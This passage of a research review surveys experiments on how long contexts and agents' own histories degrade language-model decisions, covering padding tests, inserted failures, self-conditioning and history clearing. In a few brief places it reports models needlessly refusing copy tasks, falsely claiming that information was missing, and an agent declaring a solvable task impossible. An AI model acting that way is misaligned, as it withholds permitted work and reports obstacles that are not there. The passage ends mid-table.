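According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), more than 95% of the tokens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, come in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that pretraining texts also contain almost no records of agents at work. Their team at NVIDIA added a later stage with sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, made up mainly of material from software projects, with about a tenth from agent transcripts. In one comparison, the added stage raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.7% to 63.5%, but only to 60.5% without the transcripts. In a longer run, the share of attempts at a harder benchmark that failed by filling the context window fell from 4.1% to 0.6%.

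*TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned agent transcripts into three kinds of exercises, such as reconstructing a file after a series of edits. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on any one kind did better on all 12 agent benchmarks than one trained without them.

These gains fit the idea that agents do badly in long sessions because they have seen too few of them. But the extra training also taught the models about software and tools, so the gains can't be credited to length alone. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from training command-line agents on sequences longer than 32,768 tokens, although most of its transcripts already fit within that limit. Long training also doesn't remove the decline. One of NVIDIA's models, trained at up to a million tokens, scored 94.1 on a long-context test at 8,000 tokens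 and 76.6 at 256,000. Adding a 256,000-token training stage beforehand raised the score at 256,000 tokens to 79.7.

Developers also filter the transcripts they train on. Singhal and colleagues removed unfinished runs and repetitive loops. Peng and colleagues rejected transcripts with too many errors, though they valued those in which the agent recovered. A session with nine failed repairs may therefore be rarer in training than one would expect from its length. No firm prediction about entropy follows from this explanation, but one would expect worse calibration, because the model has had little chance to learn how often it is right in such sessions. The evidence for this explanation comes from benchmark scores, not from measurements inside the models.

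### What each explanation predicts when the context changes

A researcher can compare these explanations by keeping the problem the same and changing the text around it. The table shows the expected effect on decision quality.

| Change | Dilution | Rare distances | Imitation | Training coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant text before the evidence | Worse | No change | No change | Worse if such lengths are unfamiliar |
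| Add it between the evidence and the decision | Worse | Worse | No change | Worse if such lengths are unfamiliar |
| Replace failed actions with sound ones of equal length | Little change | No change | Better | Better if repeated failure is unfamiliar |

Training coverage is the hardest to test from outside, because developers rarely disclose which agent histories their models trained on.

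## Experiments that lengthen the input and keep the problem fixed

To isolate the effect of length, researchers take a problem that a model can solve from a short text and add text, called padding, that leaves the answer unchanged. An ideal reasoner would score the same with and without padding. Language models often score lower with it, but the loss ranges from nothing to almost all of a model's accuracy, depending on the model, the task and the kind of padding.

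### Early benchmarks

The simplest test, the needle in a haystack, hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. Models soon scored almost perfectly, and three later benchmarks made the task harder. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) varied the position of the relevant passage and found that models used it best near the beginning or end of the text. RULER (2024) added tasks that combine several facts and found that models could use far less text than their makers advertised. NoLiMa (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence, and accuracy then fell faster as the text got longer. In an example that Chroma quotes, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the hidden sentence is only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

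Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in these papers. The tests also don't show whether a model that answered wrongly failed to find the relevant sentence, or found it and used it badly.

### Losses when the model can copy out the evidence

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two failures. They split each problem into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays by Paul Graham. The tasks were adding up three numbers from a list of 50, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and writing short Python functions (HumanEval). In a separate run, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question, and only exact copies counted.

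With 30,000 tokens of essays, the accuracy of two small open models fell sharply. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 96% to 11% on the sums, and Mistral 7B dropped from 34.8% to zero on the Python functions. Llama had already lost 59 of those 85 percentage points at 7,500 tokens. The paper's abstract gives the losses as 13.9% to 85%, but its detailed results at 30,000 tokens range from 12.3 to 85 percentage points.

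The best evidence comes from tasks on which the models still copied accurately from the longer input. Llama copied 97% of the exam questions correctly both with and without 30,000 tokens of essays, but its accuracy in answering the questions fell from 63.2% to 39.0% when the essays were added. Mistral copied the list of numbers correctly 99% of the time but got only 2% of the sums right, down from 68%. "Perfect retrieval" doesn't describe every case, since Mistral's success at copying the exam questions fell by 28.9 points. And a model that can copy the evidence when asked may still overlook it when solving the problem.

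Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction. In one version they replaced the essays with spaces. In another they put the spaces first, so that the evidence came right before the question. In a third they masked the padding, so that the model couldn't attend to it but its tokens still added to the distance between the evidence and the question. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at 30,000 tokens of padding.

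| Model and task | Accuracy without padding (%) | Essays between | Spaces between | Spaces before both | Masked padding between |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, sums | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, exam questions | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, Python | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
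| Mistral, mathematics | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, Python | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

(The team ran each experiment once. Accuracy without padding varied by up to about six points between versions, and each loss is relative to its own version.)

Masked padding takes no attention away from the evidence, so dilution can't explain the losses in the last column. When the spaces come first, the evidence stays close to the question, so an unusual distance between the two can't explain the losses in that version. Both versions show losses on every task. Either the losses have more than one cause, or the cause is something the two versions share, such as the growing distance between the question and the first tokens of the text, which tend to attract a lot of attention.

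In one of the paper's examples, the text defines *x*₁ as 100, *x*₂ as equal to *x*₁, and *x*₃ as *x*₂ + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model restated the conditions correctly and wrote that *x*₂ equals 100. It then answered that it couldn't determine *x*₃ because it didn't have the value of *x*₂.

Larger commercial models of the time were much steadier. Du and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models with up to 30,000 spaces in the input. GPT-4o and Gemini still got every sum right. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on the mathematics problems and Gemini gained 6.2, and neither lost more than 3.9 points on any other task. But Claude's accuracy on the exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would average 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. The team didn't measure copying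 in these three models, which sometimes refused to recite the text.

The paper's remedy is to have the model first copy out the relevant evidence, then answer in a second call that contains only the copy and the question. This works only if the model copies the right evidence. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, the method raised Mistral's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without padding, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%, so part of the gain doesn't come from shortening the input. For GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, the gain was at most four points.

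### Spaces and masks as neutral padding

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking is not a fair way to measure the effect of length, because it leaves a long gap in the text's positions and such gaps never occur in training. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in padding and asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, the model was right 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same padding, accuracy fell to about 50%.

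Spaces are not neutral padding either. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% when the padding consisted of spaces. Some of the losses Du and colleagues measured may therefore come from how unusual the input was rather than from its length. This doesn't apply to the essays they used, which are ordinary prose and usually caused the largest losses. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning, and didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens.

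Liu also filled the context with statements in the same form as the hidden one. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of these, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Almost all of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same word. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens without such statements, accuracy was at least 97% in all five models tested. Liu concludes that models fail at retrieval because statements compete for attention, and that length matters little. But if two statements give different codes for the same word and nothing marks one as correct, an ideal reader would have to guess too. Adding such statements therefore changes the problem as well as the text around it. In a coding agent's history, by contrast, the order of events usually shows which copy of a file is current.

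### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma tested larger models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on much longer texts. Its main experiment was a needle test, in which the model must answer a question from a sentence hidden in padding. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The padding was either Paul Graham's essays or research papers. For each question, Chroma wrote eight versions of the hidden sentence, some closer to the question's wording than others, and tested every combination at eight lengths and 11 positions. In short texts, the better models could answer from any version. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question. The sentence's position made no notable difference.

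Chroma then added distractors, sentences that nearly answer the question, such as one about advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drops grew as the input got longer. When Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, all 18 models did better than with the original, coherent text. Both versions were the same length, so length alone can't account for the difference.

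A comparison closer to ordinary use involved 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. One prompt contained the entire chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and the other only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short prompt. Letting the models reason before answering helped with both prompts, but they still did better with the short one. The prompts differed in more than length, because with the full history the models had to find the relevant parts themselves, sometimes among distractors.

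Model families failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often responded that they couldn't find the answer. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Sonnet 4 answered that the chat history didn't contain the dates, although it did. Such responses account for much of the Claude models' large gap between the two prompts. In the needle test with distractors, the GPT models gave the most wrong answers, often confidently. Both kinds of response count as failures in an accuracy score. But an agent that reports that information is missing can search again or ask the user, while one that is confidently wrong will probably act on its mistake.

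In Chroma's last experiment, models had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. All the models copied less accurately as the text grew. Some kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and most of the Gemini models began to produce unrelated words at around 500 to 750 words. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89% of the tasks, in some cases citing a risk of reproducing copyrighted material. The problem isn't fixed in this task, because a longer text also requires a longer answer. The score is adjusted for length, so isolated errors at a constant rate wouldn't lower it as the text grows, but a longer answer gives a model more chances to make an error that ruins the rest of the copy.

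### Choosing from a fixed list

Most of these tasks ask a model to write an answer, but an agent often has to choose among a limited set of actions. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a system from TypeSafe AI built for such choices. Jev receives a text and a list of options and outputs a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The paper compares it with two ordinary language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa and on BABILong, which hides short facts in the text of books. All three models became less accurate as the context grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, even though the possible answers were limited.

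On BABILong questions that depend on a single sentence, all three models were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle of the text, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%. *Lost in the Middle* described this dip in 2023, and it still occurs in some recent models, although Chroma didn't find it in its needle test. Duan and colleagues also report that Jev's accuracy on another benchmark, LongBench, was 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on texts of around 20,000. But the longer texts came with different questions, which may have been harder.

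### More text or more options

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, found that padding the input with irrelevant text did little or no harm in some models. They had three open models pick the passage that answers a question (HotpotQA) and pick a diagnosis from hospital records (MIMIC). They kept the options the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of padding. The table shows the results in percentage points.

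| Task and model | Accuracy without padding (%) | Change with 7,520 tokens | Average change over six lengths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passages, Phi-4-mini | 72.0 | +2.5 | +6.4 |
| Passages, Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Passages, Qwen3-30B | 99.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Diagnoses, Phi-4-mini | 35.0 | −5.0 | −3.6 |
| Diagnoses, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | −8.5 | −6.5 |
| Diagnoses, Qwen3-30B | 80.0 | −3.0 | −2.5 |

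Padding did essentially no harm to accuracy on the passages, and Phi-4-mini improved. All three models lost some accuracy on the diagnoses, and Llama lost 8.5 points. With 200 questions per task, changes of a few points may be due to chance.

Adding options lowered accuracy far more. On 1,000 passage questions, going from 5 options to 160 lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama and from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the right diagnosis 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. More options also make the prompt longer, so Lin and colleagues compared short and long descriptions of the same number of diagnoses. With 160 options, the longer descriptions increased the prompt from about 13,000 to 20,000 tokens but didn't consistently reproduce the loss in accuracy. As the list grew, the models also came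 to favour options near the top. With 160 diagnoses, 81% of Llama's choices came from the first fifth of the list, although the correct answers were evenly spread. Splitting the list into small groups, or shuffling it several times and combining the answers, raised accuracy by about 20 points.

Two other experiments had similar results. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models had to process many items in one prompt. When the number of items stayed fixed, their success rates stayed about the same even after irrelevant text more than doubled the prompt's length. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) found that padding had little effect on most models, although English padding made one Korean model perform much worse.

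These results are strong evidence against the idea that every added token makes a model worse, but they don't show that long histories are safe. The padding in *Overwhelmed by Choice* was one short paragraph, repeated, which stated that it was irrelevant to the question. An agent's old test reports don't include such a statement. More options also make a task harder for anyone, since there are more wrong answers to reject.

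Du and colleagues tested the same Llama model, which allows a rough comparison at about 7,500 tokens. Its score fell by 59 points on the sums padded with essays and by 15.9 points on the exam questions padded with spaces. With the self-described filler, its score fell by 8.5 points on the diagnoses and did not fall on the passages. With the model and the length roughly constant, the harm ranged from severe to none depending on the task and the padding.

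### Newer models and stable averages

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) show in *The Illusion of Robustness* that a stable average can hide large changes on individual questions. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks and collected 20 answers to each question with and without the padding. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points overall, but it fell by an average of 26.2 points, after a correction for chance, on the tenth of the questions that the padding harmed most. The overall drop was small because the heavy losses were limited to a small share of the questions and the model did better on some others.

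Much of this instability doesn't require a long context. Ten tokens of made-up words were enough to change some answers. For GPT-5.4, the loss on the worst-affected questions kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much steadier, although some questions were still affected. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that padding can make models reason less.

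*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) used much longer inputs to test whether models could trace links between scientific papers through their reference lists. As the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with at most 100 questions at each length, the test could easily have missed a real decline of ten points. It also had no short version for comparison, so it could not detect any loss of accuracy before 200,000 tokens.

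Few of these experiments cover the range of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens in which users report trouble. The exceptions are Chroma's experiments, which used models from 2025, and the RULER tests of GPT-4o by Du and colleagues. Without the copying step, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.4% at 4,000 tokens to 88.2% at 128,000 on one RULER task, and gradually from 71.2% to 63.2% over the same range on the other.

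### From answers to actions

Almost all of these experiments score an answer as right or wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 and any other answer 0, expected regret is the error rate, so a fall in accuracy from 63% to 39% raises regret from 0.37 to 0.61. An agent's actions rarely have such simple values. For example, a model that misremembers a line of the login file can break a working program if it edits without checking, but if it reopens the file first, the mistake only adds a step.

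Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's wrong answers to a question vary or repeat the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues collected enough answers to tell these cases apart, but they measured only whether each answer was correct.

The padding consists of essays or spaces, whereas an agent's history can include the model's earlier attempts, the results of its actions and outdated versions of the file it is about to edit. A closer test would add the padding to the history of a running agent and record what the agent does next.

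## Experiments that change the history and keep the situation fixed

Researchers can test whether an agent's history makes it act worse by saving its situation partway through a task, changing the recorded history in some copies, and letting the model continue from each. Every copy has the same files or rooms and the same number of actions left, so the best achievable result is the same. If the model succeeds less often in the changed copies, the changed history made it choose worse actions and raised its regret.

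### Failures inserted into a household agent's history

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured how failed actions that remain in an agent's history affect its later actions. The small open model Qwen3-8B had 20 turns for each household task in ALFWorld. In ordinary runs, it succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% of the time when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history. But the model makes more errors on hard tasks and also fails them more often, so this comparison doesn't show that the errors in the history lowered the success rate.

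The team therefore branched from states saved a quarter or halfway through a run. In one branch they inserted one to three failed turns, each with an invalid command and its error message. These turns changed nothing in the simulated household and used none of the remaining actions. In another branch they inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The table shows how success changed compared with the unmodified history, in percentage points.

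| Branch point | Inserted turns | Failed turns | Neutral turns | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A quarter of the way | 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| A quarter of the way | 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| A quarter of the way | 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| Halfway | 1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Halfway | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Halfway | 3 | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

In the third row, three failed turns lowered the score by 8.2 points, and three neutral turns of equal length lowered it by 5.6. About two thirds of the loss therefore came from having three more turns in the history, and the other 2.6 points came from the content of the failed turns. When a single turn was inserted at the same branch point, its content accounted for most of the loss, 3.8 of 4.7 points.

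The harm from neutral turns grew with their number, but the extra harm from failures didn't grow steadily. If the model had simply been imitating its errors, we would expect each further copy to add to that extra harm. Three repeats at the first branch point gave nearly the same numbers, but they all used the same tasks, so they don't show how much the result would vary with other tasks.

Diluted attention is unlikely to explain why the neutral turns did harm. The model could write at most 256 tokens per turn, so three extra turns are short compared with the thousands of tokens of padding that did little harm in *Overwhelmed by Choice*. The model may instead give a neutral turn more weight than a stray paragraph because the turn looks like part of the agent's own past.

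Wang and colleagues also deleted the agent's actual failures from the history. Removing the latest one raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The two results come from different sets of runs, because only runs with at least two failures can have two removed. Some agents in the second set may have been stuck in a loop, which would explain the large gain. Deletion also shortens the history, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of content from the effect of length.

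The team then trained models to make fewer invalid calls. On ALFWorld, this raised Qwen3-8B's success rate to 41.2%, compared with 31.2% after training on task success alone. The gain may come partly from cleaner histories, but the training also directly taught the model which commands are valid.

### Errors in a running total

A long task can fail more often even if each decision is as good as the one before. If a model is right with probability *p* at every step and can't recover from an error, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. The chance of success falls to one half after this many steps:

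*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

At 99% accuracy, that is about 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested whether accuracy at each step stays constant in practice.

Each model received a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Every turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and output only the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the most reliable one, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the runs went on.

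To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, so an earlier error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

Models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so the longer history itself reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Greater size largely removed the effect of length in this task, but not self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but got worse when the history contained errors.

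Reasoning before answering removed this effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when the earlier answers were right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. The researchers suggest that accuracy may have held up because training rewarded correct answers rather than likely continuations. They also suggest that leaving the reasoning from earlier turns out of the history may have helped, because the model then worked on each turn afresh.

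Ordinary models (Gemma 3) still made more errors when their history contained errors, even when the prompt asked them to think step by step. When the researchers removed the reasoning from earlier turns, the models stopped reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it. They copied the format of their earlier answers as well as repeating their mistakes.

Most current agents can reason before they act, so self-conditioning may be weaker in them than in these older models. But a running total is easy to recompute from the list of words. An agent fixing a login bug has to rely on some of its earlier conclusions, because rechecking them all would mean repeating most of the work.

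The paper tried three other remedies:

- **Checking.** When the prompt asked models to recheck the total at each turn, Gemma 3 improved at first but filled its context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
- **A sliding window.** Showing Gemma 3 only the latest turns helped, and shorter windows helped more. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, which is rarely true of a coding session.
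- **Majority voting.** The researchers sampled several answers from Gemma 3 at each turn and kept the most common one. They matched the number of samples to the tokens that step-by-step reasoning would have used, but accuracy rose only slightly.

Voting helped only a little, which suggests that many of the wrong totals were the model's most likely answers, as with the confidently wrong agent in the earlier example. This evidence is indirect, because a vote doesn't measure how widely the model spread its probability across answers.

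### Counting, adding and recognising duplicates

A single accuracy figure can also hide which part of a task goes wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B 400 records one at a time, with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, add two numbers, and flag the record if its code had appeared before. The model's answers, including the wrong ones, stayed in the history.

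Over 20 runs, the count was right at all 8,000 steps. The error rate for processing the current record, which included the addition, stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step. But the chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

In the late errors, the model either missed repeats of codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier or flagged new codes as repeats. It flagged a new code once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second. It was no worse at spotting repeats from 5 or 40 steps back. The error rate also rose in runs with no earlier errors of any kind, so self-conditioning doesn't explain the whole increase, although only five such errors occurred in the second half on each of the two machines used. The task also changes as the history grows, because the model has more old codes to compare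 with each new one.

Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each new record. The block didn't stay in the history, so at step 100 it lengthened the prompt only from about 5,900 to 6,700 tokens. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, but the block had no detectable effect on how the current record was processed. An effect this large on the count is hard to attribute to the extra length of about 800 tokens. Other kinds of blocks, including a list of the codes already seen, also disrupted the count.

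Another test showed that the model's count depended on what it had written before. Serval added 10 to one count in the history, and all 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When a line stating the correct count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

A single correction was less reliable. In a further experiment, the irrelevant text appeared before every record, and Serval gave one reminder after the first counting error. Of the 15 runs that made such an error, five never returned to the correct count, and four recovered for at least five steps before going wrong again. A reminder at every step prevented all counting errors, while neutral text of the same length did not. If coding agents behave in the same way, telling an agent once that the bug is elsewhere may not be enough to correct it after it has repeatedly written that the bug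 is in the login file. But Serval tested one small model on one artificial task, and reasoning might change the result.

### Attention to earlier responses

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for signs of imitation inside a model. As the history grew, the model paid more attention to its own earlier responses, while its attention to messages from the environment stayed fairly stable. They focused on a pattern they call diagonal attention, in which each token of a new response attends to tokens near the same position in earlier responses. For example, the tenth token attends to tokens near the tenth position.

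A model that copies its earlier responses would plausibly show this pattern. But the pattern could also arise harmlessly if every response follows the same format, and the team doesn't claim to have proved that the pattern causes bad decisions.

Their most direct test of behaviour used a maze. The agent always started from the same square, but its history showed either moves that led straight there (left, left, up, up) or moves that went back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agent then had 60 steps to reach the goal.

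Agents with the back-and-forth history explored less effectively. When the harness kept only the latest six turns, they reached the goal in just 3.1% of 64 runs. The four original moves soon dropped out of this window, but by then the agent had replaced them with similar moves of its own. (The two histories also show different squares of the maze, so part of the effect may come from information rather than imitation.)

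The team got better results by clearing the history periodically. The harness let the history grow to 12 turns, cut it back to the latest one, and let it grow again. After the same bad start, agents reached the goal in 32.8% of runs. The history averages about six turns under both rules, so average length can't explain the difference. But right after each clearing, the model sees almost none of its earlier responses and can break out of a loop.

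Wan and colleagues also compared these rules in eight environments, including the maze, ALFWorld, simulated shopping and word games. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Model | Full history | Latest six turns | Periodic clearing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

The two small open models scored about ten points lower with the full history than with six turns, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 1.4 points lower. On some tasks GPT-4o-mini did better with the full history, scoring 62.0 instead of 52.5 on ALFWorld and 45.5 instead of 37.8 on shopping. But it did worse in the maze, where it scored 62.0 with the full history and 82.0 with six turns.

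These scores come from whole runs, in which different actions soon lead to different situations, so they are weaker evidence than the maze test, which fixes the starting square. Shortening the history also removes useful information along with old mistakes.

A closer comparison on ALFWorld shows both effects. The team compared periodic clearing, which can keep up to 11 turns, with the six-turn window by running Qwen3-8B 16 times on each of 50 tasks under each method. Periodic clearing scored at least 30 points higher on nine tasks and at least 30 points lower on one. It helped when the agent had to remember which places it had already searched. In one task where the shorter window did better, an agent with the longer history decided that the task was impossible and kept typing "exit" until the harness cleared its history.

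The team also trained models to be less influenced by their own history. They had a model choose two actions in the same situation, one after reading its full history and one after reading only the latest turns. They kept the pairs in which the actions differed and trained the model to prefer the action from the shorter history. They never scored either action, so the method assumes that the action from the shorter history is usually better.

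Training raised Qwen3-8B's average from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing. Diagonal attention fell by more than 10%. But Llama 3.1 8B's score with the full history barely changed, going from 48.3 to 47.9. The trained Qwen3-8B still scored 13.5 points lower with the full history than with periodic clearing, so training removed only a small part of the problem.

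### Newer models and mistakes that have consequences

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models in simple environments, and most of the histories were well under 50,000 tokens. Serval's longest prompt had 24,401 tokens. Two papers from November 2026 use newer models, but neither varies the length of the history while keeping its information the same.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers saved 319 situations in which an agent had stored a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over with one of four versions of the history. In each situation, the researchers checked up to three squares that still needed a correct entry, usually including the one with the mistake.

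| Version of the history | Squares filled correctly (%) |
|---|---:|
| Unedited | 50.1 |
| With a neutral note added | 50.6 |
| With a note that identifies the mistake and gives the correct entry | 65.8 |
| Rewritten as if the agent had stored the correct entry | 43.7 |

The neutral note made no measurable difference, unlike the neutral turns in ALFWorld. The model did worse with the rewritten history than with the original. The rewritten history contained the correct entry and no visible mistake, so a model that simply copied from its history should have done better. But the wrong entry was still stored in the grid, and the history now implied that the square needed no more work.

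That can't be the whole explanation, because 4.1 of the 6.4 points lost came from other squares. The paper doesn't explain those losses. Other models made the mistakes, so the experiment doesn't test whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 imitates its own mistakes.

These results are consistent with the gains from deletion in ALFWorld. The deleted failures there were mostly commands the environment had rejected, so the history still described the household correctly without them. But when a mistake has changed a file or a database, the record of that mistake is evidence about the present situation.

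Deleting a failed call from the context can also lead a model to repeat it. Pakhomov and colleagues note that when Gumaan removed the failed call and let small models try again, the models repeated that call more often than in any other condition and succeeded no more often. Without a record of the failure, the context contains no new information that would change the model's choice.

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the environment as well as the history. They stopped an agent in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, just after it changed a database. They either kept or undid the change, and either kept the message reporting success or replaced it with an error message. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the task.

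| Message in the history | Change undone (%) | Change kept (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reports success | 28.5 | 48.9 |
| Reports failure | 45.4 | 38.5 |

A false report of success lowered scores by 17 points, and a false report of failure lowered them by 10. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure and in 4% after a true report of success. The test covered eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6, and in six of them the effect of the message clearly depended on the state of the database.

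False evidence can mislead even an ideal reasoner, but an agent can often check the database before it acts. The losses suggest that the models often relied on the message instead.

A record of failure can also be very useful to current models. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models control a simulated robot arm in tasks with hidden traps, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns counterclockwise. After a failed attempt, the simulation returned to exactly the same scene, and the agent tried again with its full history. In a separate run, a fresh agent started without that history. The table shows the share of tasks solved within three attempts.

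| Model | With history (%) | Without history (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79 | 58 |

In tasks with a single trap, the agents succeeded only with the history in 20% of cases and only without it in 1%. The traps were designed so that repeating the first approach would fail, so a record of that approach was especially valuable. The agents may still have imitated some of their earlier mistakes, but what they learned from the failed attempts outweighed any harm this caused.

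## Experiments that separate misreading from bad choosing

An agent that edits the login file for the tenth time may have missed the user's remark that the cause lies elsewhere, or it may have understood the remark and chosen the same edit anyway. A clearer history would help in the first case, but perhaps not in the second. The wrong edit alone doesn't show which happened, because models can copy out their evidence perfectly and still answer wrongly.

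*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) separated misreading from bad choosing by asking models about both the facts and the next action in the same situation.

### Facts and actions tested separately

The researchers saved 19,663 states, each made up of a goal, an agent's history and the actions available next. Most came from three text-based simulators: ALFWorld, a grid world called BabyAI-Text, and the cooking games of TextWorld. The rest came mainly from customer service and coding. Scripted players produced the simulator histories, and some took random or invalid actions so that the histories would contain failures and detours.

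For each state, a system chose the next action and answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was holding. It answered each question without seeing the others. An action counted as correct if it was among the best ones given what the agent had seen so far.

Seventeen of the 18 systems give a probability for each listed option without written reasoning. Fourteen of these, including Jev, are decision models or adapted versions of ordinary models, and the other three are ordinary open models with reasoning switched off. The eighteenth system, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, reasons before it answers. The table shows the four possible outcomes for the six most accurate systems, as percentages of all states.

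| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong | Share of errors with all facts right |
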